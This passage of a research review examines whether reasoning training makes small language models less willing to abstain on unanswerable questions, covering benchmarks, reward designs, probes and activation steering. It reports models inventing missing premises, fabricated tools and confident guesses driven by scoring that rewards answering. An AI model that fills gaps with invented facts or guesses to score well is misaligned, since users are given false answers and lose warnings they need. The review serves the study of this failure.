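Neither of these reasoning models is small. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o1, the benchmark's other dedicated reasoning model. o1 abstained correctly 66 percent of the time, as often as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Without a matching instruct model for comparison, o1's score doesn't show what its training changed, but it does show that a reasoning model can abstain about as often as a typical large instruct model.

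The benchmark's small-model evidence on training comes from Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Its correct abstention rate was 43 percent after fine-tuning on example answers and 53 percent after training on human preferences. The rate then fell to 51 percent after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model is rewarded when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. The 70-billion-parameter version's rate fell by one percentage point at the same stage. Tülu 3 does not write the long traces of a dedicated reasoning model, so these small losses are better evidence about the effect of the reward than about the effect of reasoning.

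### Giving s1.1 more room to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, while keeping its weights the same. They cut off the trace after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and forced a final answer. Accuracy rose with larger budgets. Correct abstention did not improve on GSM8K-Abstain, the stripped version of a set of grade-school word problems, and it fell on UMWP, a collection of word problems that other researchers had made unanswerable.

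The DeepSeek model followed a similar pattern on the other two mathematics and science datasets. On the word problems, it often finished reasoning in fewer than 512 tokens, so a larger budget made little difference. The results for o1 were mixed. It abstained correctly on 63 percent of the unanswerable science questions at low reasoning effort, 78 percent at medium and 60 percent at high. Its rates on the two mathematics sets changed by no more than 3 points across effort levels.

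The weights of s1.1 stayed the same, so its training cannot explain the decline on UMWP. Longer reasoning may have given the model more opportunity to invent the missing information. But a small budget can also produce accidental abstentions, some of which a larger budget would remove. A model that has to answer halfway through a calculation may reply that it cannot determine the result, which counts as correct on an unanswerable question even if the model did not detect that information was missing. If accidental abstentions are part of the explanation, the model should also abstain more on answerable questions when its budget is small.

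### Small reasoning models and their instruct versions

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to small models. Four of its six pairs are small: Qwen3-4B-2507, Phi-4-mini, Falcon-H1-7B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The models in the other two pairs have 32 billion parameters each.

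The questions came from *AbstentionBench* and QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are grade-school math problems with one necessary value removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the reasoning models to stop and abstain as soon as they noticed a gap. Even so, every reasoning model was worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the answerable ones correctly. Overall, the instruct models were better at abstaining than at answering correctly, mainly because of four of the six pairs.

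Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training, but their statistical test compares the gap between answering and abstaining in the two groups. That gap would also widen if training raised answering accuracy and left abstention unchanged. The test is therefore weaker evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention than a direct comparison of abstention rates, such as the one in *AbstentionBench*.

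The reasoning traces were probably longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones (the statistical model put the probability at 85 percent). The four models that the researchers later trained averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. A judge model found that the first remark about missing information came within roughly the first quarter of the trace, so the model could have stopped before writing most of the text. The instruct models showed no clear difference in length, and a comparison group of 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

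### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether further training could restore abstention in four small reasoning models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. About 60 percent of the training questions were unanswerable. Each model wrote several responses to each question, and training raised the probability of the responses that scored above the average for that question.

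The researchers compared three rewards. The first depended only on whether the model answered or abstained correctly. The second also subtracted a small penalty for each token beyond a set length. The third, called SURE, penalised only the reasoning that followed the first mention of missing information:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) ÷ n

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If the judge finds no such sentence, the penalty is zero. Suppose a trace first mentions missing information in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and ends in a correct abstention. The reward is 0.625, but it would have been about 0.92 if the trace had ended at sentence 12. Every correct response earns more than 0.5 and no incorrect response does, so a model can't gain by giving a wrong answer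 quickly.

All three rewards increased abstention. The abstract reports an average gain of 14.7 percent for SURE, while the results section reports an average rise of 17.5 percentage points in a sentence about all three rewards. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points with SURE, 2 with the accuracy-only reward and 9 with the length penalty. A general increase in refusals therefore cannot explain most of the gain, at least for SURE and the accuracy-only reward.

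The accuracy-only reward often restored more abstention than SURE did, although the paper's title credits efficient reasoning. The next table shows the *AbstentionBench* results for the three 4-billion-parameter models, with subjective and false-premise questions separated from the rest.

| Reward | Correct abstention, subjective or false premise | Correct abstention, other questions | Accuracy, other answerable questions |
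|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 69% | 72% |
| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 69% |
| Accuracy with length penalty | 73% | 84% | 64% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 72% |

On stripped grade-school problems, SURE clearly beat the accuracy-only reward in Phi-4-mini, roughly tied with it in Qwen3-4B and did worse in the other two models. SURE's advantages were shorter traces and, on *AbstentionBench*, better accuracy on answerable questions.

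The accuracy-only result also gives the best evidence about the cause. That reward shortened the traces on unanswerable questions only slightly, from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens, yet abstention rose sharply. A model can therefore reason at length and still abstain often, provided that its training rewards abstention. This does not prove that the lack of such a reward caused the original drop in abstention, since adding the reward could help even if the drop had another cause. The test questions also came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

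### The hallucination tax

A before-and-after comparison of the same model gives more direct evidence about the original loss. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Two were base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two were instruct models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every problem in the standard version had an answer, so "I don't know" always received 0, even though the prompt gave that response as an option when the model did not know the answer.

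The researchers measured refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions. Refusals fell in every model on every set. On the 600 problems they took from UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 percent before training and 8 percent afterwards.

They then repeated the training with 10 percent of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which the model earned the reward only by saying that it did not know. OpenAI's o3-mini created these by altering competition problems, for example deleting a key condition or asking about an object the problem never mentioned. In a manual check of 300 samples, about 87 percent of the rewrites were judged valid.

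The table compares refusal rates after standard training and after training with the 10 percent mixture. SelfAware is a set of 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | UMWP, standard | UMWP, with mixture | SelfAware, standard | SelfAware, with mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
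| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

In the three larger models, changing one tenth of the training problems had a very large effect on abstention. Both runs used the same training method and number of steps, and the models still learned to solve mathematics problems by reasoning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning for reasoning does not have to suppress abstention.

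The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems in its training data before it refused to answer most of them. Its refusal rate, averaged over the three unanswerable sets, stayed near 15 percent when unanswerable problems made up 1 or 10 percent of the training data, but reached about 90 percent when they made up 30 percent. The researchers do not isolate the reason. The model's size is one possibility, but it was also the only model specialised in mathematics, and its responses had a lower token limit.

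Mixing unanswerable problems into the training data lowered accuracy on answerable ones. When 10 percent of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K fell from 90 to 85 percent. When half were unanswerable, average accuracy on the answerable mathematics sets fell from about 55 to 45 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

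The 99 percent refusal rate on SelfAware should be interpreted with more caution, because Shi and colleagues tested no answerable factual questions. The model may have learned to recognise unanswerable questions, or it may now refuse most questions that are not mathematics problems. Many SelfAware questions also have no answer that anyone could know, so refusing them does not show that a model can recognise which ordinary facts it never learned.

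More recent work suggests that very little training can restore a model's willingness to abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for ten steps on a single problem with a missing premise. Each model learned to match the word choices of a frozen copy of itself whose prompt included two sentences about abstaining. Abstention improved across seven benchmarks, but the models' internal ability to detect a missing premise did not change. If ten steps can restore abstention, reasoning training probably left that ability intact and changed how readily the models act on it.

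### What else changes with reasoning training

One problem with comparing instruct and reasoning models is that the reasoning model often was not trained from the instruct model it is paired with. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek built its 8B distilled model on Llama 3.1 8B, and Tsvilodub and colleagues used Meta's instruct version as a stand-in for the comparison. If the distilled model never went through Meta's instruct training, it may never have learned the habit of abstaining that it appears to have lost.

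The same problem affects a result on factual questions. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,136 unattempted questions for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct but only 102 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Yao and colleagues trace that distilled model to the base model as well.

Two of the 32-billion-parameter pairs have different problems. Qwen3-32B is a switchable model, so its pair compares two modes of the same weights. In the Olmo 3 family, the instruct model has also had reasoning training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how Olmo 3's developers first fine-tuned a shared model on reasoning traces, then developed the instruct and reasoning versions from it. A difference between those two versions could come from what the instruct model learned later.

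Training data can change abstention considerably even without long reasoning traces. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but their correct abstention rates on *AbstentionBench* are 51 and 66 percent. This 15-point gap is not much smaller than the 20-point gap between the DeepSeek model and Llama 3.3, so ordinary differences in training data could also explain some of the larger gap.

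Response style also affects measured abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues normally judge only the final response, so part of the drop they measure may come from models expressing doubts in the hidden trace instead. The user still loses the warning, but the model may be no worse at recognising what it doesn't know. Shi and colleagues avoid subtle judgements by counting only the exact phrase "I don't know" in a box, so their measure would miss a model that explains in other words what is missing.

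Most reasoning training also shifts the subject matter to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and this may affect factual knowledge. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found more hallucination in small distilled models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, than in instruct models of the same size. Yao and colleagues found that the direction of the effect depends on the training method. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 8B distilled model scored 47.2 percent, compared with 63.2 percent for its base model. MiMo-7B fell from 45.4 to 15.5 percent after reinforcement learning alone. GLM-4-Z1-9B, which was fine-tuned on reasoning traces and then trained with reinforcement learning, scored 50.6 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for an earlier instruct model.

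These figures measure correct answers, not abstention, and the recipes came from different developers. They still matter because a model that can recall fewer facts has more reason to abstain. If a distilled model knows less and also abstains less, it has become worse at judging when to answer.

### Training with and without a reasoning step

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) came closest to separating reasoning from the rest of the training in *The Reasoning Trap*. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools, such as a calculator or a weather service. One version had to write a reasoning trace before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. Both had the same training data, reward function and settings.

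They then asked 296 questions that the model could answer only with a particular tool, such as what time it was in a named village, and gave it no tools. The correct response was to say it lacked the means to answer. The original model invented a tool or its output in 34.8 percent of cases. This rose to 41.4 percent after training without reasoning and 90.2 percent after training with reasoning. When the prompt offered an irrelevant tool instead, the three rates were 54.7, 63.6 and 100 percent.

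The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 percent, so a general decline in instruction following does not explain the result. Yin and colleagues also found that the model made up tools more often when they trained it by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which involved no tools.

However, the two versions did not learn the training task equally well. The reward was 0.22 for the original model, 0.28 after training without reasoning, and 0.45 after training with it. The reasoning version had become much better at using tools, which may partly explain its tendency to call them. Comparing the two versions at equal reward would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of better tool use. The experiment also does not show whether the cause is the changed weights or the trace that the model writes before each response.

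Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, without changing its weights, raised the rate of invented tools from 4.1 to 5.4 percent when no tools were available and from 36.2 to 56.8 percent when an irrelevant tool was available. Reasoning before answering can therefore make a small model invent tools more often, even without further training. Inventing a tool differs from misremembering a fact because the prompt shows which tools exist, so the result may not carry over to questions about the model's own knowledge.

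### What a cleaner test would hold fixed

A cleaner test would start with one small instruct model and train two copies on the same questions, some of them unanswerable. Only one copy's examples would include reasoning traces. The final answers would be identical, including any expressions of doubt, so that neither copy learned a more cautious style. Because examples with traces are much longer, researchers could match the number of training examples in one run and the number of tokens in another.

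Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on reasoning answers and direct answers. Their design is a partial template for testing whether training a model to reason makes it less willing to abstain, but such a test would need unanswerable questions in both training and testing.

Each trained copy would then answer the test questions with and without a reasoning trace, to separate the effect of the training from that of the trace. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used this approach to study how varied a model's responses are, giving three Olmo 3 7B reasoning checkpoints an empty thinking block to remove the trace. The checkpoints come from successive stages of training, so testing them on unanswerable questions could also show at which stage abstention falls.

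The test should include missing-premise problems and questions about ordinary facts, some that the model knows and some that it does not. Without the known facts, a model that has learned to refuse everything outside mathematics would look well trained. The scoring should count premise denials separately, as Thakur and colleagues did for Minecraft, because neither *AbstentionBench* nor the hallucination tax study does so.

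## Why can a model notice that it lacks information and still answer?

A model can notice that information is missing and still answer because nothing in how it generates text forces it to act on what it has written. After writing "the problem doesn't give the price", it can admit that it doesn't know the answer, or it can continue with "assume the price is $10". Training determines which continuation is more likely, and most training rewards answers. That would explain how ten steps of training restored abstention in *AbstentionOPSD* without improving the models' internal ability to detect a missing premise.

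Researchers say a model "notices" missing information when its reasoning trace includes a statement that something is missing, or when they can distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones by measuring the model's internal activity. Neither implies that the model is aware of the gap as a person would be.

### From a missing premise to an answer

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about how many slices of pizza are left after Jenny gives a third of the pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself. Nobody can answer it without knowing how many slices the pizza had. If a model assumes 12, it subtracts 4 for Bill, 3 for Mark and 2 for Jenny, which leaves 3. If it assumes 24, the same steps leave 8. The arithmetic is correct both times, and a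 reader who sees only the final answer may never learn about the assumption.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, print excerpts from real traces of small reasoning models. One problem asked for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] but didn't define the operation ⊗. In one trace, the model noted that the only information given about ⊗ was that it combines two nonzero numbers, and that this might not be enough. It then considered whether ⊗ was associative, which would make the two bracketed terms equal and the answer 0. But it didn't settle on that assumption, and kept returning to the wording of the problem until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

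In a trace about a different problem, the model was asked how much a customer would save by buying an appliance through a television advertisement. It added a $9.99 shipping and handling charge that wasn't in the question, and it did reach a final answer, 6. The part of the trace that Liu and colleagues print contains no remark that anything is missing. The model may have failed to notice, or it may have answered a different question from the one it was asked, which is how *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) explains such errors.

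Larger models behave similarly. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information. The model wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. They found that reasoning models often identified a missing premise early in the trace, then reread the question repeatedly and guessed at what the user had meant.

### Measuring the gap

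Gu and colleagues use the term "detection-to-abstention gap" for the difference between recognising that information is missing and abstaining. To measure it, they had a judge model read each response to an unanswerable question and decide whether the response recognised the missing information. The judge also decided whether the final answer was an abstention. Two rates describe the result:

detection rate = unanswerable questions on which the model recognises the gap ÷ all unanswerable questions

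abstention at detection = questions on which it recognises the gap and abstains ÷ questions on which it recognises the gap

Gu and colleagues estimate how often a model abstains when it detects missing information by dividing its overall abstention rate by its detection rate. This estimate is valid only if the model detects the gap whenever it abstains. Five annotators checked 200 abstentions and found that the model had detected the gap in all of them.

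The only small model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, recognised the gap in 45.3 percent of the unanswerable questions but abstained on only 18.6 percent. It therefore abstained on 41.1 percent of the questions where it recognised a gap. Out of every 100 unanswerable questions, it recognised a gap but did not abstain on about 27. On about twice as many, 55, the judge found no sign that the model had noticed a gap.

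The gap may also be smaller than these figures suggest, because the judge could count a passing doubt as recognition even if the model later dismissed it. A model that writes "maybe something is missing" and then concludes that nothing is missing has misjudged the question, which is different from recognizing that the question has no answer and giving one anyway.

### What small models recognise when asked

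Liu and colleagues tested recognition more directly in five small models: the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, and three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek distilled. They used unanswerable competition mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. In the prompt, they told the models not to add assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information.

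On the 284 unanswerable problems in the test set, the models often failed to abstain, more often by never finishing than by giving an answer. The table shows the results. Its last three columns concern an intervention described below.

| Model | Abstained | Answered | Never finished | Abstained, with intervention | Accuracy on answerable problems | Accuracy, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
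| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 28% | 55% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 25% | 54% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 25% | 38% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 17% | 36% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 18% | 28% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The measured abstention rate depends heavily on how researchers treat unfinished responses. If Liu and colleagues had excluded them, as Thakur and colleagues do, the rate for R1-Distill-Llama-8B would have been 38 percent instead of 17. On simpler word problems, where traces are shorter, most failures were answers rather than unfinished responses. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered half of the unanswerable problems and almost always finished.

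Liu and colleagues interrupted the traces of failed responses to find out what the models had recognised along the way. In traces that never finished, they stopped the model at each "wait" and made it answer immediately, which produced a correct abstention in more than half of the cases. In traces that led to an invented answer, they stopped the model at each paragraph break. This produced an abstention in a smaller but notable share of cases, which rose with model size.

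Some of these abstentions could be accidental, because the model had to answer too early. To check, the researchers also asked the models at each stopping point why the question was unanswerable, and the models often gave the correct reason. But asking this tells the model that the question has a flaw, so the result shows that the models could find the flaw once told to look for one. It is weaker evidence that they had already found it.

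The internal evidence doesn't depend on such a hint. For each model, Liu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate whether a question is answerable. They trained it on activations from throughout the model's reasoning traces on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probe's accuracy rose steadily as the model reasoned, and for most models it exceeded 80 percent by the end.

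The probe also worked on word problems from a separate collection, so it had probably learned more than the phrasing of the altered competition problems. It could still have relied on the style of the trace, because a model writes differently when it is repeating itself without making progress than when it is solving a problem. A probe can also show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it to choose its answer.

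Liu and colleagues argue that the models recognise the problem but lack the confidence to abstain. At the stopping points, models that went on to fail gave "I don't know" less often than models that went on to abstain, and assigned it lower probability when they did. Despite the paper's title, these results support weak recognition more than they support the idea that a model knows the question is unanswerable and answers anyway.

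### Monitoring the model and intervening

If the internal signal is too weak to change the response, a separate program can read it and act on it. Liu and colleagues ran the probe at the end of each segment of reasoning. When the estimated probability that the question was unanswerable passed a threshold, their system inserted an instruction into the trace and ended the reasoning early. The instruction warned that the question might lack information, prohibited assumptions, and required the model to output "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on anything missing.

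Abstention on the competition problems rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, with little change in accuracy on answerable problems. Much of the gain came from responses that would otherwise never have finished. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of unfinished responses fell by 43 points and the share of invented answers by 10. Across the five models, invented answers fell by a quarter to almost a half.

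When the researchers ended the reasoning trace early without the instruction, invented answers became more common on the competition problems, rising from 17 to 30 percent in Qwen3-8B. With the instruction but no early stop, that model abstained on 74 percent of the unanswerable problems, almost as often as with both. A model forced to conclude tends to answer unless the prompt makes abstention a likely continuation.

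The system can also abstain correctly without correctly explaining why. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate reached 61 percent, but the model gave the correct explanation for only 53 percent of the unanswerable problems. The inserted instruction suggests the conclusion, so a model can follow it without identifying what information is missing.

### Making the model decide first

Gu and colleagues trained the model itself to make the decision, with a method they call Judge-Then-Solve. Before solving, the model writes a short assessment inside its reasoning trace. It lists what the question provides and what it asks for, checks whether the information is sufficient, and concludes with "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it concludes with "UNANSWERABLE", it must end its reasoning and abstain. For the pizza question, it would write that the total number of slices is missing and stop before assuming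 a number.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 1,091 examples of this format. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the format, giving a response that matched the verdict, and answering or abstaining correctly. The next table compares the trained 14B model with the original, the original prompted to check for missing information first, and a version trained with reinforcement learning but without the new format.

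| Method | Detection rate | Correct abstention rate | Abstention at detection | Answerable questions attempted | Correct rate on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| Check-first prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 92.4% | 86.8% |

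The model abstains almost every time it detects a gap, partly because the format requires it to abstain once it has written "UNANSWERABLE". The higher detection rate is more impressive. If the original model had abstained every time it recognised a gap, it would still have abstained only 45.3 percent of the time, so most of the rise to 88.5 percent depended on recognising gaps that the original model had missed. Requiring a model to examine the question before solving it seems to help it notice missing information, as well as abstain when it does.

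The method worsens performance on answerable questions, and the drop may be larger than the table shows. Gu and colleagues appear to calculate the correct rate only from questions that the model attempts, since one version of a larger model has a correct rate higher than its attempt rate. If so, the share of all answerable questions that the 14B model answered correctly fell from about 92 to 80 percent. The training also shortened the model's average response to unanswerable questions from 2,606 tokens to 349.

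### The arithmetic of guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models favour answering because the usual scoring rules make guessing the best strategy. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score for answering is:

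p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining earns zero. A model with probability p of being right then scores higher on average by answering than by abstaining when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With no penalty for wrong answers, k is 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which gives it a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

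If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) applies this penalty to small models, scoring a missing answer as 0 and a wrong one as −1. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Answering with a 60 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 points when there is no penalty, 0.2 when the penalty is 1, and −0.6 when it is 3.

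Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt to indicate how cautious the model should be. For a threshold t, their penalty is t ÷ (1 − t), which is the same rule rearranged. They list 2 as the penalty for a threshold of 75 percent, but their formula gives 3.

The same arithmetic shows how a model could recognise that information is probably missing and still answer. If it is 90 percent sure that a premise is missing, and would have an even chance of solving the problem if nothing were missing, its overall chance of being right is 5 percent. Without a penalty for wrong answers, answering is worth 0.05 points on average, while abstaining is worth nothing. A 1-point penalty lowers the value of answering to −0.9.

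Rewarding abstention has a similar effect. In the outcome part of Gu and colleagues' reward, abstaining earns 1 point on an unanswerable question and loses 1 on an answerable one, while a wrong answer earns 0. In the same example, answering is still worth 0.05 points, but abstaining is now worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which makes it a much better choice even though wrong answers are penalized no more than before.

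The incentive works through training, which makes high-scoring kinds of responses more likely, and the habit can carry over to questions that look like those in the training data. The model doesn't calculate p before it responds. The incentive also applies to instruct models, so it doesn't by itself explain why reasoning models usually abstain less. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards usually gives them more training under the rule with no penalty.

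### A direction for abstention

Researchers can also change how readily a model abstains by altering its internal activity, without retraining it. Itai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, using pairs of questions such as the one about *Pride and Prejudice* and the invented *Starlight Reverie*. A model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer of Qwen3-4B represents a token as a list of 2,560 numbers, called its activation. At each layer, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each question. They averaged these activations separately for 64 questions that called for abstention and the 64 matching questions that the model could answer, then subtracted the second average from the first. Scaling this difference to length 1 gave an "abstention direction" for that layer.

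Researchers computed separate directions in a model's activations for unknown entities, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Adding a multiple of one of these directions to the activations in the middle layers made the model more likely to abstain, and subtracting it made the model less likely to abstain. Random directions of the same strength had no clear effect, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the model.

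The researchers asked the model when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without saying which bill. Normally the model answered 1940. When they added the direction for ambiguous questions, it wrote in its trace that the question was ambiguous and asked the user to specify the bill. Subtracting a direction could make the model confabulate. When asked when an invented baseball team last had a no-hitter (a game in which the opposing side gets no hits), the model first replied that it did not recognise the team. After the researchers subtracted the direction for unknown entities, it gave a date in June 2023.

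Adding a direction also made the model abstain on questions it could answer, so the directions control a general tendency to decline at least as much as they control whether the model recognizes its ignorance. They may also mix different ways of declining, since Itai and colleagues count replies such as "not a recognized baseball team" as abstentions rather than premise denials.

Steering had nearly the same pattern of effects with reasoning on and off. For each layer, Itai and colleagues measured the abstention rate after adding or subtracting a direction, then compared the two modes. The correlation averaged 0.94 for the abstention rate and 0.93 for over-abstention. Steering mostly worked best at the same layers in both modes.

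The correlation of 0.94 is consistent with both modes using some of the same internal machinery to decide whether to answer. But it doesn't show that the modes abstain equally often. If abstention rates at three layers were 10, 20 and 30 percent in one mode and 50, 60 and 70 percent in the other, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The 0.94 figure also doesn't show that a reasoning trace changes abstention by moving activations along these directions. To test that, researchers would have to track the activations while the model reasons without interference.

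The evidence that different kinds of ignorance share a signal is weaker. At the layers where steering worked best, the directions for ambiguous questions and unknown entities had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) also suggests that models need more than one signal. In five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, confidence in an answer helped identify correct answers but barely separated wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones.

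In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten instruct models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. The higher score predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6 percent of the time. The difference between the scores usually distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance, but the answer token still scored higher on 27 percent of the unanswerable ones.

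Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small set of components. Those that promoted answering acted in earlier layers, and the later ones that promoted abstaining were often too weak to reverse the result. This may explain how a model can detect that it lacks information and still answer. Because the measurement was taken before the first token, it doesn't show whether a reasoning trace would strengthen the later components or reinforce the effect of the earlier ones.

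### When a trace helps the model check itself

A reasoning trace could help by letting a model check its work. A model that answers directly may begin its answer before it reaches the step that needs the missing number. With a trace, it can reach that step first and then decide not to answer. The rising accuracy of Liu and colleagues' probe and the Minecraft experiment both fit this view. In the Minecraft experiment, reasoning made small models abstain more once they had documents to check.

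Gu and colleagues found further support with a check-first prompt, which instructed the model to verify that it had all the necessary information before reasoning further, and to state what was missing. Without any training, the 14B model's abstention rate rose from 18.6 to 52.7 percent, as high as with reinforcement learning alone. The same model therefore abstains far more often when it uses the trace to examine the question before trying to solve it. The result doesn't show that reasoning beats direct answering, because the model reasoned in both cases.

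A strong reasoning model can also abstain often without such a method. Fan and colleagues removed a number from each of 582 grade-school problems and found that OpenAI's o1 abstained on 55.7 percent, the highest rate of any model they tested. Two models without reasoning training abstained on about 54 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 16.5 percent.

A model's trace may not contain a real check even when its verdict is right. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) removed a necessary fact from a set of facts and rules, then asked large models whether a conclusion followed. In one set of 84 correct verdicts that the conclusion could not be proved, only 34 explanations cited the missing fact. In another set of 91, only 11 percent did. GPT-5.5 also declared facts missing that were in the prompt.

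Checking is most likely to work when the error leaves evidence in the trace. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined failed solutions to mathematics problems and found a false equation in only 32.9 percent of them. In one of the others, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, a step the problem didn't call for, but did every calculation correctly. A program that checked the trace for inconsistencies found none.

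An assumed premise is easier to catch than a misremembered fact, because it usually introduces a number that the question doesn't contain, such as the 12 slices of pizza. This fits the Minecraft results, where two of the three small Qwen3 models abstained less often when they reasoned from memory.

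## Does reasoning make a small model's stated confidence more accurate?

Reasoning usually makes a model's stated confidence more accurate on problems that reasoning helps it solve. The evidence on factual questions is mixed, and in the most detailed comparison of small models, those trained to reason were worse calibrated than the instruct model. On harder problems, much of the improvement comes from the model getting more answers right while its stated confidence stays high, so a model can become better calibrated without becoming more willing to admit ignorance.

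### How researchers obtain a confidence score

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one, either as a number ("80%") or as a phrase ("highly likely"). This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text. Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can instead use the probability it assigned to its answer. They can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the word "True". Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten responses give the same city, the confidence in that city is 70 percent.

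The meaning of a reasoning model's stated confidence also depends on when the model states it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning trace, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence stated after it, which estimates whether a particular answer is right.

The stated confidence of small instruct models could be much more accurate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. In the conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B changed mostly with the number of turns, not with the evidence.

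### Scoring confidence by hand

Suppose a model gives these six invented answers.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 5 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 6 | 60% | No | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

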